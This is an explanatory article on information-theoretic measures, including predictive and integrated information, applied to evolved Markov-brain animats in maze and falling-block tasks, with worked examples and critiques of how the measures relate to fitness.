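# Information-theoretic measures applied to evolved animats and artificial agents

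## Small evolved agents and the tools used to measure them

An animat is a simulated agent with a few sensors, a small controller and a few motors. Its controller usually evolves in simulation rather than being written by a programmer. Since about 2010, researchers in artificial life, who study lifelike processes by building them in software, have bred animats over tens of thousands of generations and computed how much information the controllers process, store and combine as they improve. These measures come from information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty that Claude Shannon founded in 1948. Some researchers want to measure the complexity of a nervous system, others the autonomy of an agent. Some hope, more ambitiously, that such measures might show how far an agent pursues goals.

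There is no agreed definition of a nervous system's complexity, so proposed measures of it are hard to evaluate. *Integrated Information Increases with Fitness in the Evolution of Animats* (Edlund, Chaumont et al., 2011) uses fitness, the task score that determines how many offspring an agent leaves, as an independent standard for judging them. Biologists can measure fitness directly only in the simplest organisms and must estimate it in hindsight for the rest, but in a simulation the experimenter sets the score and knows it exactly. If a measure does not rise as an agent gets better at exploiting its environment, it probably does not reflect complex information processing.

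Animats are also small enough to describe completely. The controllers in these experiments have 8 to 16 on-off nodes, and so 256 to 65,536 possible states. The experimenter can list every connection and record every state that occurs. Albantakis (2021) argues in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata* that testing a measure on such agents also forces researchers to make vague ideas about autonomy explicit.

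### How a Markov brain works

Most of the experiments use the same kind of controller, a Markov brain. It is a network of nodes joined by logic gates, and a genome encodes both the wiring and the function of each gate. Hintze, Edlund and colleagues (2017), in *Markov Brains*, set out the design in detail. In the classic version a node is either on (1) or off (0), and every node is a sensor, a motor or an internal node. One cycle runs as follows:

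1. The world sets the sensor nodes.
2. All gates read their input nodes at the same moment and write their results into the nodes for the next time step. If several gates write to one node, early versions switch it on when any of them writes a 1.
3. The simulation reads the motor nodes and moves the animat, which changes what the sensors will pick up next.

A gate in a Markov brain connects to only a few nodes, typically at most four inputs and four outputs, and can compute any logical function of its inputs. In an ordinary layered neural network, by contrast, each node feeds every node in the next layer, and all nodes compute the same kind of function.

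Hintze and colleagues give the example of a gate with two inputs, A and B, and two outputs. The first output is A AND B (1 only if both inputs are 1), and the second is A XOR B (1 if exactly one input is 1). Each row below is a combination of inputs, and the 1 marks the resulting pair of outputs.

| Input A, B | Output 00 | Output 01 | Output 10 | Output 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
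| 01 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the gate writes its outputs back into A and B, and no other gate writes to them. If both nodes start on, AND gives 1 and XOR gives 0, so the pair moves to 10. From 10 it moves to 01, where it stays. A pair that starts at 00 stays at 00. After two updates, the pair permanently records whether either node was on at the start, which is how a Markov brain gets a memory. In *Flies as Ship Captains?* (2016), a study of collision avoidance in simulated flies, a node returns to 0 after firing, so the network can keep a value only by rewriting it at every step.

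The entries in the table can be any probabilities, as long as each row sums to 1. For example, given the input 00, a probabilistic gate might output 00, 01, 10 and 11 with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Edlund and colleagues used probabilistic gates. Later experiments mostly use deterministic ones, which in the experience of Hintze and colleagues evolve faster on most behavioural tasks.

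### Genome, selection and line of descent

The genome is a list of numbers from 0 to 255, usually 1,000 to 20,000 numbers long. A program reads the list from the beginning and builds a gate wherever it finds 42 followed by 213, a marker modelled on the start codons of DNA. The next two numbers set how many inputs and outputs the gate has, the numbers after those pick the nodes, and the rest fill in the gate's table. A random pair of numbers has a 1 in 65,536 chance of being this marker, so most of a random genome codes for nothing. Some experimenters insert a few start markers in the first generation to get evolution going.

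In *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats*, Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues (2014) started from 100 animats with no gates. Each animat plays 128 trials, and its score is 1.02 raised to the number of trials it solves. The algorithm then draws 100 parents with probability proportional to their scores, so an animat that solves every trial can expect about three and a half times as many offspring as one that solves half. When a genome is copied, each number in it has a 0.5% chance of mutating to a random value. The copy also has a 2% chance of losing a stretch of 16 to 512 numbers and a 5% chance of gaining a duplicate of such a stretch somewhere else. The cycle repeats for 60,000 generations.

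Reproduction is asexual, so every animat has exactly one parent. At the end of a run, the researchers pick an animat and trace its ancestors back to the first generation. They compute the measures for animats sampled along this line of descent. The choice of animat matters little because the lineages of the final population soon merge when traced back.

The line of descent is also a better record than a list of each generation's champion. Edlund and colleagues retested their animats on ten fresh mazes and found that a generation's champion had almost always scored higher during selection than on the retest, because an animat with probabilistic gates can guess its way through a maze. On the line of descent, selection scores fell both above and below the retest scores, because luck alone does not give a genome descendants for thousands of generations.

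Neighbouring ancestors in a lineage are closely related, so they are not independent data points, and a significance test across them would mean little. The number of separate runs therefore matters more than the number of generations. Edlund and colleagues ran 64 populations, and Albantakis and colleagues ran 50 for each task. Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012), in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, ran 200 for each of two types of controller.

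### Three tasks

Edlund and colleagues' maze is a series of parallel walls, each with one door at a random position. The animat has six sensors, four internal nodes and two motors. Three sensors detect obstacles ahead, two detect obstacles at its sides, and one detects a signal in the doorways. In a doorway, the signal reads 1 if the next door lies to the right and 0 if it lies to the left or straight ahead. The signal disappears one step later, before the animat reaches the next wall, where the animat needs the information. Without the signal, no animat can exceed 70% of maximum fitness.

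The researchers worked out how their best animat solved this. One internal node goes to 0 if the signal was on in the doorway and to 1 if it was off. A feedback loop preserves the value until the next wall, where 0 sends the animat right and 1 sends it left. They confirmed which nodes mattered using knockouts, forcing a node to a constant value and checking whether fitness fell. The other three internal nodes did not affect fitness. Joshi, Tononi and Koch (2013), in *The Minimal Complexity of Adapting Agents Increases with Fitness*, also evolved their animats in a maze.

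The falling-block game comes from Randall Beer's experiments, in which an agent had to tell falling circles from falling diamonds. In the version used by Albantakis and colleagues, the animat moves along the bottom of a world 16 units wide and 36 units high, whose left and right edges are joined. Blocks fall one at a time, moving one unit down and one unit sideways at each step. The animat must catch blocks of some sizes, by overlapping them when they land, and avoid blocks of other sizes. It is three units wide and has two upward-facing sensors with a blind unit between them.

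| Task | Catch | Avoid | What the sensors leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | size 1 | size 3 | Both sensors on means size 3; direction takes two readings |
| 2 | size 1 | size 2 | No single reading settles size or direction |
| 3 | sizes 1 and 4 | sizes 2 and 3 | One reading can separate 1 and 2 from 3 and 4, but no further |
| 4 | sizes 3 and 6 | sizes 4 and 5 | Size takes a memory of at least three steps |

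Marstaller and colleagues gave their animat four sensors and had it catch blocks of size 2 and avoid blocks of size 4 in a world 20 units square, from all 80 possible starting conditions. Hintze, Kirkpatrick and Adami (2018), in *The structure of evolved representations across different substrates for artificial intelligence*, used the same block sizes and sensors in a world of 16 by 32 units. Because of such differences, fitness percentages from these papers are not directly comparable.

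The third task is path-following, which Albantakis used in 2021. The animat moves along a path with 45-degree turns, each marked by a symbol that means left or right. Its sensors register whether it is on the path, off the path or at a turn, and which symbol is there. It earns a point for each path location it visits and loses a quarter of a point for each step off the path. Any time left when it reaches the goal adds to its score. In the simplest condition the symbols always mean the same thing, so evolution can build their meaning into the wiring. In a second condition the meanings of the two symbols are random in each trial, and in a third there are four possible symbols. Here the animat has to work out during the trial which symbol means which turn.

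In *The Evolutionary Origin of Associative Learning*, Pontes, Mobley and colleagues (2019) ran a very similar trail-following task with digital organisms, which are small self-copying computer programs, and drew new turn cues for every lifetime. In one environment, 23 of 50 populations produced organisms that could finish the trail, but only three of those populations had learned the cues. The other 20 used what they call error recovery, in which an organism turns in a default direction and, if it leaves the trail, steps back and tries the other way. Error recovery scored around 80% of the maximum and learning 97% or more. So an agent that completes a task designed to need memory may have used a simpler strategy, and a low measurement of memory in its controller can be correct.

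### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy is the uncertainty about a variable *X*, in bits:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about *X* that remains once *Y* is known. Mutual information is the difference, the number of bits that knowing one variable removes from the uncertainty about the other:

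I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y)

Conditional mutual information is the same reduction for someone who already knows a third variable, *Z*:

I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y,Z)

Suppose, for example, that an animat in the falling-block game stands still while a block of size 1 drifts over it. Consider only the moments when the block is above one of the two sensors. Let *E* be the block's direction, *S* the sensor that is on now, and *B* an internal node that is 1 if either sensor was on two steps earlier. The four combinations of *E* and *S* are equally likely.

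| Direction (E) | Sensor on now (S) | Block two steps earlier | Internal node (B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | above the left sensor | 1 |
| right | left | out of sight | 0 |
| left | left | above the right sensor | 1 |
| left | right | out of sight | 0 |

The block's direction *E*, the sensor *S* and the stored bit *B* each take their two values equally often, so each has an entropy of 1 bit. All four combinations of direction and sensor are also equally likely, so their joint entropy is 2 bits and I(E;S) = 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. The same calculation gives I(E;B) = 0. Neither the sensor nor the stored bit alone carries any information about the block's direction, but together they determine it. Given *S*, the direction is still uncertain by 1 bit, and given both *S* and *B* it is certain, so I(E;B|S) = 1 bit. Someone who measured only the correlation between the internal node and the world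 would wrongly conclude that the node was useless.

Many measures in this literature are quantities of this kind applied to different variables, which can be the environment *E*, sensors *S*, internal states *B*, motors *M*, or the state of the whole network at one moment and the next.

### Observed and interventional distributions

The formulas need probabilities, which can come from two sources. Marstaller and colleagues used an observed distribution. They put the animat into its world, recorded all 16 nodes and the state of the environment at every step, and counted how often each combination occurred. Combinations that never occurred got a probability of zero.

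The alternative starts from the transition probability matrix, a table that gives the probability of each next network state from each present state. The gate table above, with its outputs fed back into A and B, is a complete matrix for a two-node network. To build one for a whole controller, Albantakis and colleagues put the network in each of its possible states, including any it never enters while playing, and recorded which states followed. The resulting frequencies form an interventional distribution.

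For the same gate, the mutual information between a network's present and next states can differ greatly depending on whether the present states are observed as the network runs or set by the experimenter. If the two-node network starts at 11 and runs for a long time, it spends nearly every step at 01. Its state then has almost no entropy, so the observed mutual information is close to 0 bits. If the network is instead set into each of its four states equally often, the next state is 00 a quarter of the time, 01 half of the time and 10 a quarter of the time, which is an entropy of 1.5 bits. Because the gate is deterministic, the present state removes all of that uncertainty, and the mutual information is 1.5 bits.

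Albantakis concludes that a value computed from observed activity depends on the task environment and on how well the recording samples it, as well as on the agent. Because an agent and its environment affect each other, a regular environment can also make successive states of the controller look as if each one produced the next. Setting the states by hand breaks this feedback loop.

Intervention has its own drawbacks. It requires knowing the full wiring, which is easy for eight nodes and very hard for a brain. It also gives equal weight to states that the animat never enters in its life, where natural selection had no chance to shape what the network does. Albantakis and colleagues compromised by computing their causal quantities from the full matrix, then averaging them over the states that the animat actually visited, weighted by how often it visited each one.

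### Fitness as a check

By Edlund and colleagues' reasoning, fitness can rule out a measure, but passing this test shows less than it may seem to. Fitness is specific to one niche, so it cannot rank animats from different tasks, just as it cannot rank an elephant against an ant. Edlund and colleagues also concede that the test is biased, because it counts only useful traits as complex.

As an animat improves, its gates connect up, more internal nodes come into use, and a bit of memory appears. A measure that tracks any of these will rise along the line of descent whether or not it captures what its inventors intended, so a rise with fitness doesn't by itself show what has been measured. Animats with equal fitness can have different controllers. Among animats that had completed every path, Albantakis found some networks with feedback between their nodes and some without. The formula for mutual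 information also has no term for an outcome that an agent might be trying to bring about.

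## Predictive and integrated information in the maze experiment

Edlund and colleagues evolved animats in a maze to compare six information measures with fitness. Some measure all the information that carries over from one moment to the next, while others measure only the information that the nodes produce jointly and could not produce separately.

### Two kinds of predictive information

Predictive information originally meant the mutual information between a data stream's past and its future. Researchers who study agents usually limit this to a single time step, and they use the name for two different quantities.

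Sensor-to-motor predictive information is I(S_t; M_t+1), the number of bits that the sensors' current state gives about the motors' next state. The maze animats have two on-off motors, so the measure cannot exceed 2 bits. It is high when an animat reliably responds to different sensor readings with different movements. Nihat Ay's group had already found that a version of this measure tracked how well a simulated robot did in a simple maze.

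Whole-system predictive information is I(X_t; X_t+1), where *X* is the state of all 12 nodes. Its maximum is 12 bits. Edlund and colleagues call it total information and use "predictive information" for the sensor-to-motor quantity. Joshi and colleagues do the reverse, so the two papers' results for "predictive information" are not comparable.

The sensor-to-motor quantity can miss memory completely. For example, a controller might have one sensor, one memory node and one motor. The sensor reads 0 or 1 at random at every step. The memory node copies the sensor's value from the previous step, and the motor copies the memory node's value from the previous step.

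| Step | Sensor | Memory node | Motor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | | |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The motor exactly repeats each sensor reading two steps later. The readings are independent coin flips, so the present reading gives no information about the motor's next state, and the sensor-to-motor predictive information is 0 bits. Over two steps, it would be 1 bit. The predictive information of the whole system is 2 bits, because the present sensor reading determines the memory node's next state and the memory node's present state determines the motor's next state.

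The door signal has already disappeared by the time an animat reaches each wall of the maze. Edlund and colleagues therefore expected sensor-to-motor predictive information to become a worse guide to fitness as animats relied more on memory. The measure would not fall to zero, because even an animat with memory reacts directly to walls at most steps.

### Effective information

Integrated information comes from a theory of consciousness. Giulio Tononi, one of Edlund's co-authors, proposes that a system is conscious to the extent that it integrates information. *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems* (Balduzzi and Tononi, 2008) explains the idea with a digital camera. A chip with a million on-off light sensors can register a million bits. But the chip as a whole integrates no information, because the sensors do not interact. The camera would work just as well if the chip were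 cut into a million separate pieces. Edlund and colleagues use integrated information as a measure of complexity, which does not require the theory of consciousness to be right.

The calculation starts from a division of the network into parts and has three steps:

1. Given the present state of the whole network, work out how uncertain its previous state remains.
2. For each part, work out how uncertain that part's previous state remains given only the part's own present state, and add these uncertainties together.
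3. Subtract the first figure from the second.

The result is the effective information across the partition *P*:

EI(P) = Σ H(Pⁱ_t | Pⁱ_t+1) − H(X_t | X_t+1)

Here Pⁱ is the state of part *i*. Effective information is the number of bits about the past that an observer loses by considering the parts separately.

Two small networks show the difference between processing information and integrating it. Each has two on-off nodes, A and B. In the first network, the nodes copy each other, and in the second, each node copies itself. All four starting states are equally likely.

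| | Nodes copy each other | Each node copies itself |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-system predictive information | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Uncertainty about the past of A, given A now | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Uncertainty about the past of B, given B now | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Uncertainty about the past of both, given both now | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Effective information between A and B | 2 bits | 0 bits |

Both networks preserve their previous state perfectly, so both have 2 bits of whole-system predictive information. When the nodes copy each other, B stores A's past and A stores B's. Neither node alone gives any information about its own past, so the 2 bits are available only when the two are considered together. When each node copies itself, considering the nodes separately loses no information.

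### The minimum information partition and the main complex

A two-node network can be cut in only one way, but larger networks can be cut in many, and the effective information depends on the cut. Suppose four nodes form two unconnected couples, and the nodes in each couple copy each other. Cutting between the couples loses 0 bits, while cutting the network into four single nodes loses 4 bits. Balduzzi and Tononi use a system of two separate couples to illustrate that 4 bits of information need not belong to a single entity.

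Integrated information, written Φ, is therefore the effective information across the network's weakest link. The partition at this link is the minimum information partition. Simply searching for the lowest effective information would not work well, because the minimum would almost always fall on a partition that separates one node from all the rest. To correct for this, Edlund and colleagues divide the effective information of each partition by

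(k − 1) × (maximum entropy of the smallest part)

where *k* is the number of parts. The maximum entropy of a part made of on-off nodes is its number of nodes, in bits. The partition with the lowest corrected value is the minimum information partition, and Φ is the uncorrected effective information across it. In the two-node examples, Φ is 2 bits when the nodes copy each other and 0 bits when each copies itself.

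Under this definition, a single disconnected node reduces the Φ of the entire network to zero, however well integrated the other nodes are. Evolved controllers often have nodes that do nothing, so Edlund and colleagues also compute Φ for every subset of nodes. The subset with the highest value is the main complex, and its integrated information is Φ_MC. In their example of seven connected AND gates, Φ is 0.269 bits for the whole network but 1.327 bits for a main complex of five gates. The search is feasible only for small networks, since even 12 nodes allow more than four million partitions.

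### Computing the measures from recorded behaviour

Balduzzi and Tononi define effective information with an interventional distribution, whereas Edlund and colleagues use the states they recorded while the animat moved through mazes. Their Φ is equivalent to a measure that Barrett and Seth (2011) designed for recorded data in *Practical Measures of Integrated Information for Time-Series Data*.

Φ can depend on whether it is calculated from states recorded while a system runs or from states set by hand. Two nodes that copy each other have a Φ of 2 bits when someone sets their states by hand, but 0 bits when they run on their own. If they start from 00 or 11, they stay there. If they start from 01 or 10, they alternate between those two states, so each node's present value determines its own past value. An evolved animat does not run on its own, because its sensors keep supplying new input,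 but its Φ_MC still depends partly on what it encounters.

Edlund and colleagues also computed three simpler quantities, all based on cutting the network into its individual nodes:

- Φ_atom is the effective information across this finest partition. It needs no search.
- Multi-information is the sum of the entropies of the single nodes minus the entropy of the whole network. It measures how strongly the nodes' states depend on one another at the same moment.
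- Atomic synergy is the whole-system predictive information minus the predictive information of each node about itself.

The three are related exactly: Φ_atom equals atomic synergy plus multi-information. It therefore combines dependence across time with dependence at a single moment.

The formula for Φ_atom makes it an upper bound on Φ, although Edlund and colleagues describe it as neither an upper nor a lower bound. Splitting a part into smaller pieces removes context that might have helped to reconstruct its past, so the summed uncertainty cannot decrease. The same argument applies to subsets of nodes, so Φ_atom cannot be smaller than Φ_MC when both are calculated from the same recordings. In the animats of Joshi and colleagues, Φ_atom was always larger than Φ_MC.

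### Fifty thousand generations in the maze

Each of the 64 runs began with 300 random genomes of about 12 genes each and lasted 50,000 generations. An animat had 300 time steps to get as far through the maze as it could. Its score was the geometric mean of ten attempts, so one complete failure brought the score to zero. The maze changed every 100 generations to stop the animats from adapting to a particular layout. The three best genomes usually passed to the next generation without mutation. The others reproduced in proportion to their fitness, with a limit of ten offspring each.

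The researchers then sampled the line of descent every 500 generations. They tested each sampled animat ten times in each of ten new mazes, for 1,000 steps each time, and computed all six measures from the recorded states. To compare runs, they used the ancestor at generation 49,000, which was early enough to be a common ancestor of the final population.

In the best run, the animat at generation 2,000 walked through any opening directly in front of it but otherwise wandered at random, and it reached 16% of maximum fitness. By generation 14,000 it could keep moving in one direction along a wall and turn back when it touched the side of the maze, which raised its fitness to 48%. Around generation 15,000 it began to store the door signal, and it finished the run at about 88%. A hand-written controller reached only 93%, because the genetic encoding never allows a probability of exactly zero,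 so every gate sometimes makes an error.

All six measures rose at first along this lineage, changed markedly when the animat started to use the door signal, and levelled off when fitness did.

Another run reached 74% with a different circuit. Its memory node is normally 1, the correct setting for a door to the left. A signal for a door to the right switches the node to 0 until the animat starts moving right. The node then returns to 1, but this has no effect on the rest of the circuit as long as the animat keeps moving right. This works because the gates take input from the motor nodes, so the animat's current movement serves as a second piece of memory. In the best run, by contrast, information flows mainly forward from the sensors and the memory node to the motors.

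### Six correlations with fitness

Edlund and colleagues ranked the 64 final animats by fitness and by each measure, and calculated Spearman's correlation between the rankings. This correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

| Measure | What it covers | Correlation with fitness |
|---|---|---|
| Φ_MC | Integration within the main complex | 0.937 |
| Φ_atom | Integration across single nodes | 0.784 |
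| Multi-information | Dependence between nodes at one moment | 0.776 |
| Sensor-to-motor predictive information | Present sensors and next motors | 0.63 |
| Atomic synergy | Prediction by the whole beyond that of single nodes | 0.553 |
| Total information | Prediction by the whole network | 0.335 |

All six correlations are statistically significant, though the one for total information is much weaker than the others. If Φ_MC had risen only because fitter animats process more information of every kind, total information should also have correlated strongly with fitness.

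Edlund and colleagues suggest that integration matters most once an animat has a memory, because it then has to combine stored information with what it senses. Their runs only partly support this. In the run that reached 74%, sensor-to-motor predictive information was a poor guide to fitness, as they expected. The best animat also relied on memory but did not show this pattern, and they could not explain why the measure tracks fitness well in some runs and poorly in others.

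They also point out that a dreaming brain's sensors and motors hardly vary, so its sensor-to-motor predictive information is almost zero, but its integrated information could still be high. They therefore consider integrated information a good candidate for a measure of consciousness. The maze experiment does not test that idea, because none of its animats were in a dreamlike state.

The correlations across runs are also harder to interpret because the final animats fall into two groups, one above 70% of maximum fitness and one below about 60%. The animats in the fitter group can use the door signal and those in the other group cannot, except for one run that used the signal but stayed below 60%. A measure that only distinguished these two groups would correlate well with fitness. For example, if half the runs were in each group, and a measure was higher for every animat in the fitter group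 but unrelated to fitness within either group, Spearman's correlation would be 0.75. It would be lower if the groups were unequal in size.

The correlations for Φ_atom and multi-information barely exceed 0.75, so they could come almost entirely from the presence or absence of one working bit of memory. The 0.937 for Φ_MC is too high for that, so Φ_MC must also order the animats to some extent within the groups. Edlund and colleagues don't give separate correlations for the two groups, so it is unclear how well Φ_MC does this.

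### The minimum complexity for each level of fitness

Joshi and colleagues repeated the experiment with 126 new runs of 60,000 generations each. The correlation between Φ_MC and fitness, calculated as before, was 0.79 instead of 0.94. They also computed a separate correlation for each run, using the animats along its line of descent. These correlations had a mean of 0.69 and varied widely, so Φ_MC and fitness can follow quite different courses during evolution.

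The researchers then plotted fitness against four measures for every thousandth generation of every run. At any given level of fitness, all animats have at least a certain value of Φ_MC. This minimum rises with fitness, but there is no corresponding maximum. Many animats lie just above the minimum, while others have far more integrated information than their fitness seems to require. Sensor-to-motor predictive information, whole-system predictive information and Φ_atom show the same pattern, although the minimum is sharpest for Φ_MC.

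Joshi and colleagues expected a lower bound because of the law of requisite variety, which the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby formulated in the 1950s. It states that a controller can only deal with as many different situations as it has different responses. An animat that navigates well must make its movements depend on its circumstances, which takes a minimum number of bits. It can have more, since the simulation doesn't penalize extra gates, whereas extra neurons in an animal consume energy. Many different circuits can also do the same job, which biologists call degeneracy. For example, the circuits that reached 88% and 74% in the earlier experiment both store the door signal, but by different means.

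This also explains the lower correlation. The correlation is high when most animats in a sample lie close to the floor, because fitness and Φ_MC then rise together, and it weakens as more animats lie well above the floor. Joshi and colleagues think the 2011 result should be interpreted this way.

A near-optimal agent, designed by hand and named *Einstein*, has little complexity beyond what it needs. Its Φ_MC is just above the minimum for its level of fitness.

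| Measure | Highest possible value | *Einstein* |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor-to-motor predictive information | 2 bits | 1.08 bits |
| Whole-system predictive information | 12 bits | 2.98 bits |
| Φ_MC | 12 bits | 1.68 bits |
| Φ_atom | 12 bits | 5.06 bits |

*Einstein* is helpful evidence because evolution did not produce it, so its position is not an accident of how these lineages developed. But it is only one design, and Joshi and colleagues did not look for controllers below the floor, for instance by selecting animats for both high fitness and low Φ_MC. The floor holds for the controllers that evolution reached in this maze, but the results do not rule out a simpler controller that does as well.

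Edlund and colleagues hoped that integrated information might eventually predict fitness where nobody can measure fitness directly. If the floor is real, a low Φ_MC would mean that an animat cannot be very good at the maze, but because there is no ceiling, a high Φ_MC would be compatible with both good and mediocre performance.

Two control experiments tested whether selection was responsible for the rise. The first drew parents at random from the start, and the animats never became fit. In the second, 64 populations evolved normally for 45,000 generations, reaching a maximum fitness of 91% and a maximum Φ_MC of 1.57 bits, before Joshi and colleagues switched to random selection. Within 1,000 generations, the best fitness had fallen to 0.03% and the corresponding Φ_MC to 0.12 bits. So mutation alone does not maintain integrated information in these animats. The experiment cannot show that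 integration itself was useful, because random mutations break all kinds of working circuits.

### What Φ_MC includes besides integration in the controller

Joshi and colleagues write that the complexity of their animats is "completely determined by the transition table" of the nodes. But they calculated their measures from data they collected while the animats navigated, so the values also depend on behaviour. This affects the second control experiment, where an animat with a fitness of 0.03% probably gets almost nowhere, and its sensors would then hardly change. Any measure computed from its recorded states would be low, even if much of its wiring were intact.

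The formula that Edlund and colleagues applied to their recordings also has a problem. Oizumi, Amari and colleagues (2016) argue in *Measuring Integrated Information from the Decoding Perspective* that integrated information should never be negative and should never exceed the information that the whole system carries from one moment to the next. The formula can break the second rule. For example, if two sensors always agree with each other and switch at random, their present state gives no information about their previous state, so there is nothing to integrate. But the uncertainty about the past is 1 bit for each sensor separately and only 1 bit for the pair, so Φ is 2 − 1 = 1 bit. That bit is the multi-information, which measures the agreement between the sensors at a single moment.

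*Einstein* breaks the rule in the same way. Its Φ_atom of 5.06 bits is larger than its whole-system predictive information of 2.98 bits. Atomic synergy cannot exceed whole-system predictive information, so at least 2.08 of the 5.06 bits must be multi-information.

It is hard to tell how much this inflates Φ_MC in the evolved animats, but there are reasons for concern. The three front sensors all detect the same wall and will often switch on or off together. Multi-information, which involves no comparison across time, correlates with fitness almost as well as Φ_atom. For the partition into single nodes, removing multi-information lowered the correlation with fitness from 0.784 to 0.553. Edlund and colleagues give no corresponding figure for the main complex. Oizumi and colleagues propose a different measure, Φ*, which stays within both limits when computed from recorded data.

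In the 2011 experiment, Φ_MC was almost always below 2 bits out of a possible 12, and the main complex was much smaller than the network. It usually contained only sensors and motors, though it occasionally included the memory node when the animat used one. The strongest correlation in the experiment therefore depends on a small group of nodes that excludes most of the animats' internal nodes, where one might expect integration to take place.

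Sensors can belong to a main complex because Φ_MC does not require feedback within the controller. If a motor copies a sensor that switches at random, the pair has a Φ of 1 bit, although the motor has no effect on the sensor. Balduzzi and Tononi likewise found that networks without feedback can have high integrated information on their original measure, though they achieve it inefficiently. In the maze, sensors can also belong to a main complex because the motors move the animat and so change what its sensors detect at the next step, even though no gate can write to a sensor. In recorded data, this influence through the maze is indistinguishable from a connection inside the controller.

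A high Φ_MC in the maze may thus reflect close coordination between sensing and moving more than integration inside a brain. A successful animat still needs that coordination, which would explain why Φ_MC tracks fitness so well. The causal measure Φ^Max, which Albantakis and colleagues used to study the falling-block game, excludes influences that pass through the environment.

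## Causal integrated information in tasks that need more memory

*From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* (Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi, 2014) introduced version 3.0 of integrated information theory and a new measure, Φ^Max, which counts only causes and effects inside a network. Albantakis and colleagues then computed Φ^Max for animats that had evolved to play four versions of the falling-block game. On average, it was highest in the version that needs the most memory, but many animats played the easier versions perfectly with a Φ^Max of zero.

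### Concepts and Φ^Max

The calculation of Φ^Max starts from the transition probability matrix, with all past states equally likely, and not from recorded behaviour as in the maze experiment. It applies to one current state of the network at a time:

1. Take any node or group of nodes in its current state. Work out which past states of the network could have led to it, and which next states could follow from it. An XOR node that is on, for example, rules out two of the four possible past states of its two inputs.
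2. Replace some of the connections with random noise, so that the group splits into two independent parts, and measure how far the distributions of past and future states shift. Find the cut that does the least damage to each distribution. The smaller of the two remaining shifts, past or future, is the integrated information of the group, written with a small φ. If it depends on which input and output nodes one considers, the largest value counts. A group with a φ above zero specifies a concept.
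3. Take a set of nodes and list all its concepts. Replace the connections from one part of the set to the rest with noise, in one direction only, and measure how much the concepts change. The smallest change that any such one-way cut produces is the Φ of the set.
4. Repeat step 3 for every subset of the network. The subset with the highest Φ is the main complex, and its Φ is Φ^Max.

The shifts are measured with the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into another. Moving a probability of 0.25 from state 110 to state 100 takes 0.25 units of work because the two states differ in one node. Moving it to state 001 takes 0.75 because all three nodes differ. Φ^Max is therefore not in bits, and its values are not comparable with those of Φ_MC, the measure used in the maze.

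The one-way cut is the most important change for animats. A part of a network belongs to the main complex only if it both affects the other parts and is affected by them. Oizumi and colleagues compare a part that fails this test to an employee who transcribes recordings of board meetings. The board affects the employee, but the employee is not part of the board because they cannot affect it.

Two nodes that copy each other are a simple example. If node A is off, B must have been off one step earlier and will be off one step later. If A's state were unknown, B would have a one-half chance of being off at each of those steps, so half of the probability has to move by one node, and the φ of A is 0.5. The φ of B is also 0.5. The pair AB adds nothing to what A and B specify separately, so the network has two concepts.

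Replacing the connection from A to B with noise leaves A without an effect and B without a cause, so both concepts disappear. Each lost concept contributes its φ multiplied by its distance from the unconstrained distributions, which is 0.5 for the past plus 0.5 for the future. The two concepts contribute 0.5 × 1 each, so Φ^Max is 1. Oizumi and colleagues get the same value for a light detector in which one node senses light and the other feeds back to it.

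The table compares this network with two others. The older Φ is the measure Balduzzi and Tononi defined in 2008, calculated with all starting states equally likely.

| Network | Concepts | Older Φ | Φ^Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B copy each other | 2 | 2 bits | 1 |
| A and B each copy themselves | 2 | 0 bits | 0 |
| B copies A, and A switches at random | 0 | 1 bit | 0 |

Integrated information theory has changed again since these experiments. *Mechanism Integrated Information* (Barbosa, Marshall and colleagues, 2021) proposed a new measure of φ for mechanisms, and *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2023) presented the next full version. The animat results here all use version 3.0 or other measures, and a newer formula could give different values for the same controllers.

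### Why some networks with memory have a Φ^Max of zero

In a feed-forward network, signals travel only from the inputs towards the outputs, so every set of nodes includes at least one node that receives nothing from the others. Cutting any connections from the others to that node therefore changes nothing, and the set has a Φ of zero.

Self-loops do not change this result. A node that feeds its output back to itself can store a bit for as long as necessary, and it can specify a concept. But a single node has no parts to cut, so it cannot be a main complex, and a self-loop adds no connection between nodes. Albantakis and Tononi (2015), in *The Intrinsic Cause-Effect Power of Discrete Dynamical Systems*, give the example of a row of cells that each copy their own state. Because the cells never interact, separating them loses nothing.

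In the falling-block game, the sensors and motors cannot belong to a main complex, because no gate can write to a sensor and the simulation resets the motors before any gate can read them. The main complex can contain only internal nodes, of which there are at most four. This rules out the main complexes typical in the maze, which consisted mostly of sensors and motors.

A feed-forward network can still retain a bit by passing it along a chain of nodes, one node per time step, and combine it later with new input. Oizumi and colleagues describe a network with feedback that has a Φ^Max of 0.76 and 17 concepts in the state they analyse. They also construct a feed-forward network, with many more nodes, that produces the same outputs from the same inputs for at least four time steps. Its Φ^Max is zero. According to the theory, the first network is conscious and the second is not. Even if one rejects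 that claim, the comparison shows that Φ^Max depends on how a controller produces its behaviour and cannot be determined from behaviour alone.

An animat with four internal nodes has little room for such chains. Albantakis and colleagues therefore predicted that longer memory requirements would favour feedback between nodes, and so higher Φ^Max. This prediction depends on the limited number of nodes because, as they point out, a controller without a main complex could in principle solve any of the tasks with enough nodes and time steps.

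### Four tasks and fifty lineages for each

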